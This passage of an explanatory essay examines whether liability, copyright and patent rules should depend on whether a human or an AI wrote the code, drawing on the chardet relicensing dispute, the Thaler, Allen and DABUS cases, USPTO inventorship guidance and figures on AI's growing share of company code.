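# Should accountability rules depend on whether a human or a machine wrote the instructions?

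## What it means for a rule to depend on who wrote the code

Accountability rules for software determine who may profit from a program, who pays when it does damage, and who must be able to fix it. They include statutes and regulations, as well as the working rules of companies and open-source projects. Lawmakers wrote many of them when they could assume that a person had written the program, so it seldom mattered whether a rule depended on that. It has begun to matter now that AI systems write a large share of new software.

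Suppose an AI system writes a short routine that shuts off a home boiler's burner when the water gets too hot. Nobody at the manufacturer changes the code, and a mistake in it causes a fire. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, the manufacturer owes the householder compensation for a defective product without any proof of carelessness (strict liability), and it would owe the same if an engineer had written the routine. If the manufacturer also sells boilers in the United States, it probably cannot stop a rival there from copying the routine, because US copyright protects only what a human author created. Of these two rules, only the copyright rule depends on who wrote the code.

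### Instructions, source code and coding agents

For accountability purposes, instructions are any text or code that a computer or an AI agent carries out. They include source code, the form of a program that programmers read and edit; configuration files, which set how a finished program behaves; and messages in which one AI agent tells another what to do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files or running programs. A coding agent is one that writes, tests and changes software over many steps with little human input.

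US copyright law has a definition close to this. Under section 101 of title 17 of the US Code, a computer program consists of "statements or instructions" that make a computer produce a particular result, whether the computer runs them as written or only after another program has translated them. The definition covers what the instructions are for and where they run, but not who wrote them. The requirement of a human author comes from elsewhere in copyright law. The boiler routine is therefore a computer program whoever wrote it, even if nobody owns it.

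Machines were producing instructions long before AI. The chip in the boiler cannot run source code, so a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the binary form that processors execute. The U.S. Copyright Office's guidance page *Computer Program that may include a videogame* treats source code and object code as two representations of one program. That makes sense for a compiler, which translates the programmer's decisions and makes none of its own about what the program is for. A coding agent does make such decisions, sometimes many, so it is harder to follow the old habit of attributing a tool's output to the person behind it.

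### Three kinds of rule

Rules can relate to authorship in three ways.

- An *origin-neutral rule* has the same result whether a human or a machine wrote the instructions. The EU directive is one: the manufacturer pays for the fire either way.
- A *human-author rule* creates a right, a duty or an exemption only if a human wrote, conceived or defined the thing in question. US copyright is one, since the right exists only for human work.
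- A *machine-origin duty* is an extra duty, such as disclosure or added checking, that applies because a machine did the writing. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, ask contributors to name any AI tool that helped with a change.

These labels describe what triggers a rule, not how strict it is. A human-author rule can give the makers of machine-written code fewer rights, as copyright does, or subject them to more regulation, if it exempts human-written systems. A rule can also be neutral in its wording but depend on a human author in practice. For instance, if liability depends on what a program's writer knew or intended, a court will have trouble finding that state of mind when an AI agent wrote the program.

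### Four jobs, and what oversight requires

Whether authorship should matter depends a good deal on what a rule is for. Accountability rules have at least four purposes: rewarding makers, compensating victims, preventing harm, and giving someone both the power and the duty to correct a system that goes wrong.

There is a fair case that authorship matters for rewards. If exclusive rights are meant to encourage people to create, they aren't needed to make a machine write code, although they might be needed to encourage the company that pays to run it. It is hard to see why authorship should matter at all for compensation, because the householder's loss is the same whoever wrote the routine. Whether it should matter for prevention is an empirical question. Extra checks on machine-written code make sense if such code fails more often, or in ways that ordinary checks miss, and otherwise waste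 effort.

Correction is the easiest job to overlook, because the other three can all go well without it. An insurer could pay promptly for every boiler fire while nobody at the manufacturer understood the routine well enough to repair it. Correction requires someone who understands the code today, and the original author may have left the company years ago.

A person oversees a piece of code only if they can find out what it does, can change or stop it, and answer for it. A householder can switch the boiler off but can't find out what its software does. A manager who signs a release form answers for the software but may never have opened it. Even specialists can lose track of what code is doing. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the AI model Claude, one employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Presumably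 that employee could still have stopped the work and still answered for it.

### How much code AI now writes

Anthropic's codebase shows how fast the change has come. Before the company released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning accepted into its shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was above 80%. Anthropic filed a registration statement for a public share sale in October 2026, and LeMagIT used the newest figure from it, 90%, in the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the company stated in the amendment that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September.

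AI's share of new code has also risen at Google, from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to figures from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai added that engineers approve all of it, as Keegan notes in *75%*. Coding agents have also spread well beyond the AI companies. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

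For oversight, the amount of code per person may matter more than the percentage. Europa Press reported from the same filing that the average daily volume of code per Anthropic engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer contributed 100 lines per working day in 2024 (an invented figure), 45 times that would be 4,500 lines, or one line every six or seven seconds of an eight-hour day, and nobody reads code carefully at that speed. Anthropic had warned in June that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not check code as fast as Claude produced it. The company has a second Claude read every proposed change before it goes in, but it told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

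These figures do not all measure the same thing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets several of them side by side. Google's 75% describes one company's new code. The software company Sonar asked technology professionals about AI's share of their code, and the 979 who answered estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of what they contributed in 2025, on average. Everyone in that survey had used AI at work in the past year, so the average for all programmers was probably lower. A survey for New Relic, another software company, covered 200 US technology managers at larger companies that already used AI for software, and 67% of them put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code output between 51% and 75%, including code that AI had substantially reworked. An average of the three numbers would not describe any real population of code.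 Surveys of tool use are even less comparable. In 2025, 51% of professional developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said they used AI tools daily, but that does not show how much of their code AI produced.

Even a single company's figures can be hard to compare. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and one quarter later the filing has a multiple of more than 45. Some of that jump must be real growth, but some could come from a change in the measure. The first figure is for a typical engineer's merged code and the second is for an average volume of contributed code, which a few people running many agents can raise a lot. Lines of code are a crude unit in any case, and the company conceded in June that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in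 productivity.

None of this changes the practical effect much. When machines wrote 3% of a company's code, a rule that depends on a human author affected a few unusual cases. At 42%, 75% or 90%, it affects much or most of what the company produces. The intellectual property scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) makes the same point about copyright in *AI has no copyright?*. He notes that software licences, company valuations and mergers all rest on copyright, and that if the popular view of the law were right, a great deal of software would have no owner, even on the very conservative assumption that AI generates a quarter of new code.

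Companies may also lose interest in measuring how much of their code AI writes. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage of AI-written code a meaningful measure at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead. This is sensible for a business but awkward for a regulator whose rule depends on authorship, since the companies that hold the evidence would have less reason to collect it.

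### Authorship comes in degrees

Anyone who reports that AI wrote 75% of some code has to decide what counts as AI-written, and there is no obvious cutoff. The boiler routine could have come about in at least four ways.

With autocomplete, an engineer types the start of a line and the tool proposes the rest. The engineer knows what the line should do and accepts or rejects the suggestion. With a prompted function, the engineer decides what the code should do and describes it in English, such as "shut the burner off above 90 degrees", and the tool writes the whole block. Anthropic dates this way of working, in which staff copied short snippets out of a chatbot, to 2023 to 2025.

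A coding agent that works from a goal has much more discretion. If the engineer tells it to make the boiler safe to leave unattended, the agent might decide that there should be a cut-off, set it at 90 degrees, write the routine, run the tests and edit three other files. Anthropic describes its own engineering in similar terms, saying that people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

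Finally, the agent that writes the routine may get its instructions from another agent. Capacity (2026) reported from a company event that a group of planning, orchestration and execution agents at Google carried out a complex migration of code from one system to another. In a set-up like that, a machine also writes the message specifying a cut-off at 90 degrees, and quite possibly no person ever reads it.

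A human-author rule has to define authorship, and the definition can greatly change which code the rule covers. If authorship means choosing the words of the code, the engineer stops being the author as soon as they ask for a whole function. If it means deciding what the program does, the engineer is still the author of that function, but not of code an agent writes from a broad goal. If setting the purpose is enough, even the longest chain of agents has a human author. Anthropic's figures for its own research and development suggest how much the definition matters. Claude takes part in more than 90% of that work, but it reaches the level the company calls AL4, where the model leads under human supervision, in only 26% of tasks, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026).

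Authorship can also be hard to prove. All four routes could produce the same ten lines of code, and nobody could tell from the lines alone which route was used. A rule that depends on authorship therefore needs a provenance record, which lists the person, tool and model version that produced a piece of code. Without one, the authorities have to rely on what the maker tells them, and a maker who would gain a right or escape a duty by naming a human author has a reason to name one.

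The same three questions apply to any of these rules, in fields as different as copyright and aviation. The first is what triggers the rule, which could be the act of writing, the harm, the sale of a product, or the use of a certain tool. The second is who is responsible under the rule, and whether that person can actually understand and change the code. The third is what happens when no human wrote the code. Responsibility might pass to whoever sold or ran the software, or to nobody if the people who drafted the rule didn't consider that possibility.

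## Copyright: the chardet rewrite and the human authorship requirement

In March 2026, a dispute over a piece of free software called chardet showed how copyright's human-author rule can affect code from a coding agent. Chardet is a small Python library (ready-made code that other programs call on) that guesses which character set a text uses, so that a program can display an "é" instead of two wrong characters. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL).

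The LGPL is a *copyleft* licence. By default, copyright forbids people to copy or change a program without the owner's permission, which an open-source licence gives to everybody. A copyleft licence gives it on the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version offers the source code under the same terms. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, requires little beyond keeping the copyright notice, so a company can build the code into a closed product without showing its customers the source.

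Pilgrim left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. An attempt to add chardet to Python's standard library, which comes with every copy of the language, failed in 2015 because the library takes only permissively licensed code, as the open-source lawyer Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy*. In 2021 Blanchard wrote that he would change the licence if he could, in a comment that Corbet (2026) quotes in *The relicensing of chardet*.

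Five years later he rewrote the library with Claude Code. The work took about five days, from a plan dated 25 February 2026 to the release of version 7.0.0 on 2 March. Blanchard first used the tool to turn his requirements into a design document for the architecture he wanted. He then started in an empty repository without the old source code, and told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or its stricter relative, the GPL. He reviewed, tested and reworked every piece with Claude, but wrote none of the code by hand. The new version kept the old name and public interface so that other programs could switch to it without changes. According to the release notes, which a reader cited in a comment on Corbet's article, it was 30 times faster than version 6 and raised accuracy on the project's own tests from 88.2% to 98.1%. The licence also changed, to the MIT licence.

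Two days after the release, Pilgrim reappeared and objected. He wrote that Blanchard had no right to relicense the project because modified LGPL code has to stay under the LGPL. He argued that calling it a complete rewrite was irrelevant when the maintainers knew the original so well, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

### Did the new code copy the old?

A clean-room rewrite is a traditional way to replace software without copying it. One team studies the original and writes a specification of what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq cloned the IBM personal computer's basic start-up software this way in 1982. Willison notes that the method used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, and that coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

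Blanchard conceded that he had not done this, since he had worked on chardet for more than ten years. He argued that separating the teams is only a way to ensure that the new code doesn't derive from the old, and that he could show this by measurement. He ran JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in source code. Version 7.0.0 had a maximum similarity of 1.29% to the previous release and 0.64% to version 1.1. Other releases were 80% to 93% similar to one another.

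A low similarity score doesn't settle whether the rewrite is a derived work. Corbet points out that if someone had an AI model translate chardet into Lisp, the score would be low, but most people would still call the result a derived work. The working records also show that Claude opened one file of the old code, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude's training data very likely included chardet too, so starting with an empty repository did not make the model equivalent to a team that had never seen the original.

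Richard Fontana, one of the lawyers who wrote the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, gave the weightiest opinion on 27 March. He saw no basis for concluding that version 7.0.0 had to stay under the LGPL. Nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any protected expression from the earlier versions that survived in the new one. He added that he would not have chosen the MIT licence himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right as a matter of copyright, and Willison leans the same way, though he calls the arguments on both sides credible. Their view fits the basic rule that copyright protects the way a program is written but lets others imitate its function. A plaintiff would need to identify the copied expression, and a general suspicion about training data would not be enough. Critics also objected that Blanchard kept the name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*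 argues that independent code deserves an independent identity, which is a fair complaint about trust but has little to do with copying.

Copyright's rule on copying is origin-neutral. A programmer who rewrote chardet by hand would face the same test, and Pilgrim's own point was that the agent made no difference. The human-author rule matters for licensing, because a licence is a permission from an owner, and if a machine wrote version 7.0.0, that version may have no owner. Blanchard seems to have seen the problem, because he later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, a permissive licence that doesn't even require users to keep a notice. Having no owner does almost no harm to a project that wants to give its code away, but it would do a great deal of harm to a copyleft project.

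### What the Thaler case decided

On the day Blanchard released version 7.0.0, the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading American case on machine authorship. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register the copyright in an image made by the Creativity Machine, a program he had built. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, and told the US Copyright Office that no human had contributed in the traditional sense. The Office refused to register the image, and in 2025 three judges of the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal.

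The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett, writing for the panel, inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, which presupposes someone who can own property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Widows, widowers and children can inherit certain rights, a transfer needs the owner's signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. Millett did not treat any one of these as essential. She noted that married women in the nineteenth century wrote works that qualified for copyright when the law forbade them to own it. But she concluded that the provisions together make sense only if authors are people. She also cited the definition of a computer program in section 101 as one of several places where the Act treats machines as tools.

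Millett found support for the same reading in the 1978 report of a commission that Congress had set up to study copyright and computers. The report described the computer as an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. That description fits a compiler better than a coding agent, but Millett used the report as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in the 1970s. On her approach, extending copyright to new technologies is up to Congress.

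Companies can't avoid the human authorship requirement by claiming to be the machine's employer. US law lets an employer count as the author of what its staff create, but Millett read that provision as passing on rights in a work that a human created first, so a work with no human author has no rights to pass on.

The decision is narrower than its reputation. The panel did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author, or how much a person must contribute when they use AI as a tool. It also did not consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, since he had raised it too late. It did say that the rule allows copyright in works made with AI as long as the author is a human being, whom it described as the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI. Hardly any programmers name the machine as sole author and disclaim all credit,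 as Thaler did, so for most commercial code the important question is how much a person must contribute.

### Prompts, disclaimers and the Allen case

No court has yet ruled on that question, but the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, that prompts alone do not make someone an author. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) quotes the Office's reason, which is that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". A person can still own what they write themselves, their creative changes to AI output, and a creative selection or arrangement of it.

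*Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), an analysis by the non-profit Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), sets out the Office's reasons. The system fills gaps that the prompt leaves. The same prompt can also produce different results, which suggests that the user doesn't control the expression. Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't help, because the Office sees each new attempt as another roll of the dice, and copyright depends on original expression, not effort.

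These reasons fit pictures better than code. A detailed specification with a full set of tests can constrain a program's behaviour far more tightly than a paragraph of description can constrain a painting. But this may not help the programmer much, because copyright doesn't cover behaviour. The engineer who asks for a routine that shuts the burner off above 90 degrees has controlled what the routine does, and the tool has made whatever small choices were left. Where a function leaves only one or two sensible ways to write the code, copyright gives little or no protection to a human's version either.

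The Office also requires applicants to identify and disclaim anything beyond a trivial amount of material that they did not create, whether it came from an AI system, another author or the public domain. A brief, general statement is enough. An American author does not need to register to own a copyright, but generally has to register before suing over one, so a software company may first encounter this rule when it wants to sue a rival. People who use AI can still register their work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the Allen case, reports that the agency had registered thousands of AI-assisted works.

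*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado, tests both the view on prompts and the duty to disclaim. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to get *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* from the image generator Midjourney. He retouched the image in Photoshop and won a prize with it at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He then tried to register the whole image and refused to disclaim the part Midjourney had made.

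Allen compares his work to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer can be an author because he chooses the subject, the arrangement and the light, even though the camera makes the picture. Photographers keep their copyright when chance plays a part in the result, and Allen argues that the Copyright Office demands a precision from AI users that it has never required of anyone else. The Office replies that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite of the results, and that a person can't become the author of expression that someone or something else produced by adopting it. According to the Office, he could probably have registered the image if he had limited the claim to his own edits.

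Each side has a point. The comparison with a camera is weaker than it looks, because a photographer arranges the scene that the camera records, while Midjourney worked out what the scene should contain. But many photographs would also fail a test based on control over the details. Both sides had filed their arguments by early 2026. The case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it, and no report of a ruling has appeared since.

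A newer suit is closer to what programmers do. Ankit Sahni gave an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and asked the tool to redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. He sued in May 2026 after the Office refused to register the result. A programmer who asks an agent to find and fix the bugs in a hand-written file is in a similar position. FSFE thinks the programmer would keep the copyright in any human expression still recognisable in the corrected file.

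Blanchard is in a harder position. He set the requirements, directed the design and reviewed every piece, but the Office treats requirements as ideas and does not count reviewing as writing. His best claim might be to the architecture. The Office let the writer of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney pictures, keep copyright in her text and in the arrangement of the pictures. FSFE suggests that a programmer's structuring of a program could count in the same way, but only if a human developer implemented the structure, and Blanchard had the tool's help even with his design document.

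### Other countries

UK law, unusually, assigns an author to a computer-generated work that has no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* interprets this, for generative AI, as usually meaning the person who enters the prompts. A British engineer who set a coding agent to work on the boiler could then be the author of the routine without writing any of it. A good accountability rule would have to do roughly the same thing when no human wrote the instructions, and pick out a person for something else they did.

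Nobody can be sure that section 9(3) works for the output of a modern AI model, because no British court has applied it to any. It may not last either. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, ministers decided against immediate reform. They would prefer to end protection for works with no human author and keep it for AI-assisted works to which a person has contributed creatively, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) explains that they are watching developments before they decide. One reason for removing the rule is that there is very little evidence of anyone using it, as SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* notes. Section 9(3) is still law for now, and Ireland has a similar provision.

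In the rest of the European Union, the position looks more like the American one. EU copyright depends on a person's free and creative choices, and in a 2024 survey most member states agreed that purely machine-made work gets no protection. A Prague court held in 2023 that writing a prompt does not generally make someone the author of the resulting image. More recently, a Munich court rejected a copyright claim to three logos made with an AI model. It did not rule out all such claims, and it accepted that a user who keeps refining prompts may end up with an output that reflects their personality. Chinese courts have upheld copyright in some AI-generated works, as the blog post *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* mentions.

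Guadamuz argued in October 2026 that the popular belief that AI output has no copyright is weakly supported. Its best-known supports, *Zarya of the Dawn*, Allen's image and the *Thaler* case, are all American. People also tend to overlook how much ordinary human work goes into what they dismiss as AI output, such as characters that someone drew by hand and then animated with an AI tool. He suggests the law may not have to change, because the existing rules may already give courts what they need.

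He is right that the question is more open than the slogan suggests, and the Munich court's remarks support him. But the Prague and Munich claimants both lost, and FSFE, looking at much of the same law, advises developers to plan for the risk by structuring their programs themselves and not letting an AI model produce a complete one. The two views are compatible. A developer who designs a system and edits what the agent writes has a decent copyright claim almost anywhere. But coding agents make it easy to state a goal and accept the result, and a developer who works that way has a weak claim in the United States and most of Europe.

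### What happens to copyleft

An owner can enforce a copyleft licence because anyone who breaks its conditions loses the permission to copy. If nobody owns the code, nobody needs permission to copy it. FSFE concludes that nobody can attach licence terms, including copyleft terms, to such code, and FOSS Force (2026) makes the same point about open-source licences in general.

Suppose a volunteer has an agent write a library for reading temperature sensors and publishes it under the GPL. A boiler manufacturer then modifies the library and builds it into its product. Ordinarily the volunteer could insist that the manufacturer offer its modified source code to people who buy the boiler. If there is no copyright in the library, the manufacturer can refuse. The original library is still public, but a repairer or safety researcher can't read the version that controls the burner. Copyleft lets outsiders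 find out what a product's software does, which they need to know to oversee the product, even though it was not designed as a safety rule.

Most projects mix human and machine work, and the human parts keep their protection, but it is difficult to show which parts those are. An owner who sues over copied code may have to prove that people wrote it, and the disclaimer in the owner's registration could help the defendant.

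A licence might still bind people as a contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California let programmers proceed with claims that GitHub and OpenAI had violated open-source licences (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers*, 2024). But a contract needs the other side's agreement, and someone who can lawfully take the code without agreeing has little reason to agree.

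The same lawsuit shows how programmers can lose credit when an AI tool uses their code. The programmers complained that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their code without their names and licence terms, and sued under a US law that forbids people to remove such information from a work. EFF (2025) pointed out that they did not claim copyright infringement. On 16 September, the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury, but upheld the dismissal of the claim about removed information. The judges reasoned that, on the facts alleged, Copilot removes nothing because it creates new works that never contained the information. They declined to consider a separate theory about the code that went into the tools, because the programmers had not properly raised it. Copilot's output can therefore be a new work that nobody owns and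 that need not carry the earlier programmers' names.

Rewrites like chardet's also threaten copyleft because they could free people from licences on code that humans wrote. Corbet fears that if telling a model to rewrite a program is enough to remove its copyleft terms, many people will do it. Meeker is less alarmed. She thinks copyleft has been in slow decline for years, and that maintaining a separate version of a program nearly always costs more than complying with its licence. Her second point is weaker if an agent can also do the maintenance.

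### Records, concealment and secrecy

The human authorship requirement gives companies a reason to keep records of what people contribute. The law firm Sterne Kessler recommends that clients document their creative contributions when they use generative AI. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, businesses are already documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets.

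Records of this kind are useful for oversight, but a file that proves an engineer made creative choices doesn't prove that anyone at the company can repair the code today. Companies are also assigning engineers to the commercially valuable code. A boiler's cut-off routine is a few lines long and worth almost nothing as intellectual property, so copyright gives the manufacturer no reason to put an engineer on it, although it is probably the part of the program that most needs one.

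Blanchard oversees version 7.0.0 of chardet, though he may not be its author in the legal sense. He has reviewed all of it, can change it, and defends it in public under his own name. By contrast, plenty of older software has an undisputed copyright owner but nobody left who understands it.

Owners also have a reason to hide what machines wrote, and the code itself rarely reveals it. FSFE warns that some developers may feel pressured to conceal their use of AI to avoid licensing trouble. The U.S. Copyright Office is also exposed to concealment because it examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it. An applicant who hides the use of AI will often keep the part of the claim that an honest applicant gives up.

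The Software Freedom Conservancy, another free-software organisation, recommends that contributors record which AI system and version they used and how it helped, in machine-readable form alongside each change in the project's history. This provenance record is better suited to oversight, and it would be worth having whatever courts decide about ownership.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable and secret, whoever or whatever produced it, so it avoids the authorship problem. Copyright lets a company publish its source code and still forbid others to copy it. A company that doubts its copyright can't rely on that protection, so it has more reason to keep its code secret. The size of this effect is unclear. Most companies kept their commercial source code closed long before AI, so the effect would mainly be on code they might otherwise have shared with customers, researchers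 or the public.

### Liability without ownership

People can still be liable for harm caused by a program that has no copyright. Copyright determines who may stop others from copying a program, while a claim for compensation depends on other things, such as who sold the product, who ran it and whether they were careless.

A company can owe damages if its AI-written code infringes someone else's copyright, even if the company has no rights in that code itself. If an agent reproduces a protected program closely enough, whoever distributes the result is generally liable, and in most countries not knowing what the model had copied is no defence, as FSFE explains.

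Ownership may have a small effect on liability. Open-source licences usually include a disclaimer of warranty, under which users take the software as it is and cannot hold the authors responsible if it fails. The disclaimer is part of the same licence that gives users permission to use the code. If nobody owns the code and users need no permission, the disclaimer is less certain to bind them, although it might still count as a warning. A maintainer who publishes machine-written code could then have less protection from claims than one who wrote all of the code by hand.

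## Patents: the inventor must be a person

Copyright lets a rival imitate what a program does, but a patent owner can prevent even that. If a manufacturer patents a method of controlling burners, a competitor that writes new code for the same method still infringes. In return for this power, the owner must publish how the invention works. The patent generally lasts 20 years from the application. It ends in numbered sentences called *claims*, which define what the owner controls. Each claim lists features, or *limitations*, and a product generally infringes the claim only if it has all of them.

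The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines patent applications, says in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) that patent rights belong first to the inventors, who can then assign them to an employer or anyone else. Inventors must also sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are the original inventors.

The inventor is whoever had the idea. Paying for the research or building a working version of another person's design doesn't make someone an inventor. US courts call having the idea *conception* and define it as "the formation in the mind of the inventor" of a firm and lasting idea of the whole invention in working form.

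### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, who lost the American copyright case over his machine's picture, had already sought patents for two inventions that he credited to DABUS, an AI system he had built. From 2018 he filed applications that named DABUS as the sole inventor, and he maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception. The American and British authorities accepted this claim, so their courts never examined whether DABUS had invented anything on its own.

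The US case depended on the meaning of "individual", the word the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. The Supreme Court had already held that the word normally means a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), three judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, found no sign that Congress meant anything else. Congress had used "himself or herself" for inventors, not "itself". An inventor must also submit a sworn statement of belief. The judges had no evidence that an AI system can form such a belief, and they noted that Thaler had submitted the statement on DABUS's behalf.

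Thaler pointed to a section of the Act under which the way an invention was made should not count against it. The judges replied that this section is about whether an invention is obvious, not who can be an inventor. They also distinguished inventors from infringers, for whom Congress used the broader word "whoever", which includes companies. If a program written by a coding agent happens to use somebody else's patented method, the manufacturer that runs the program can infringe just as if an engineer had written it.

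Thaler also lost in the UK Supreme Court, in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). Lord Kitchin, writing for a unanimous court, held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, meaning a human being. He also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned DABUS and therefore its inventions, much as a farmer who owns a cow owns the calf. The Act contains a complete code for who may obtain a patent, and anyone other than the inventor must claim through a human inventor. An invention is also not a physical thing that could pass to the machine's owner.

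*Tomorrow you shall cease to be a marionette*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, identifies a weak point in this reasoning. The Act defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the word "person" doesn't appear in that definition, so Kitchin had to find it elsewhere in the Act. Maling (2023), in *End of the line*, notes that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had presented DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool.

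In Germany, one version of Thaler's application named him as the inventor and noted that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, as JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions* recounts. The German Federal Court of Justice (2024) accepted it. The judges agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but they required much less of the human. According to WIPO's *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, a person's contribution is enough if it substantially influenced the overall success. The note about DABUS was legally irrelevant, so the patent office could not reject the application because of it.

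The German judges were lenient for a factual reason. Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* quotes their view that no system looks for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". If that is right, there is always a person to name as the inventor. But the judges based this view on the state of scientific knowledge in 2024, and humans have less influence when one agent sets the goal for another.

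Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law organisation. That left in place a 2025 ruling that only a natural person's invention can be patented. The lower court had asked legislators to consider the wider question. South Africa, by contrast, has granted patents that name DABUS as the inventor.

### Two sets of guidance from the US Patent Office

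Very few applicants name an AI system as the inventor, as Thaler did. Usually a person invents something with an AI system's help. The Federal Circuit expressly left open whether such inventions can be patented, and the USPTO has answered that question twice.

In February 2024 the USPTO borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about which members of a team count as joint inventors. Under the *Pannu* factors, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality relative to the whole invention, and do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors. The agency applied this test even to one person working alone with an AI system, which in effect meant comparing the person's share with the machine's.

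On 28 November 2025 the agency, under a new director, withdrew all of this. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies *Pannu* only to cases with several human contributors. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a joint inventor. When an engineer works alone with one, the only question is whether the engineer conceived the invention. USPTO now treats AI systems like laboratory equipment, software and research databases, as tools that "may provide services and generate ideas" for a human inventor.

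Patent lawyers disagree about how much this changed. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls it a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) argue that both documents rest on the same court decisions and only the emphasis has changed, towards more flexible examiners and more patents. The law itself probably hasn't changed, since neither document binds a court, but an applicant's chances at the patent office may well have improved.

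The USPTO says the same standard applies to every invention, whether or not anyone used AI. This is true of tools, since an engineer with a coding agent faces the same test as an engineer with a pencil. But only a human can pass the test, so the source of the idea still matters. If a colleague thinks of a new control method, the colleague is the inventor and the company can get a patent, but if an agent produces the same method, there may be no inventor. The law professor Ryan Abbott, who argued Thaler's American appeal, defends a principle of legal neutrality that would remove this kind of difference.

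The comparison with laboratory equipment is misleading because a thermometer does not propose inventions. USPTO cites the Supreme Court's 1853 decision on Samuel Morse's telegraph to show that inventors may take ideas from elsewhere. The decision let Morse draw on books and on conversations with scientists, but if one of those scientists had described the complete telegraph to him, Morse would not have been its inventor. In 2024 the agency conceded that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them, but the 2025 document does not include this concession.

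### Applying the test to a coding agent

Suppose an engineer looks after an apartment building with twelve boilers. She tells a coding agent to cut the gas bill without leaving anyone short of hot water. The agent returns a program that predicts demand and fires the boilers in an order nobody has used before. The engineer reads it, runs it, and recognises that it is good. Assume the scheduling method is also not obvious and is the kind of thing US law allows patents on, which is often difficult to show for software.

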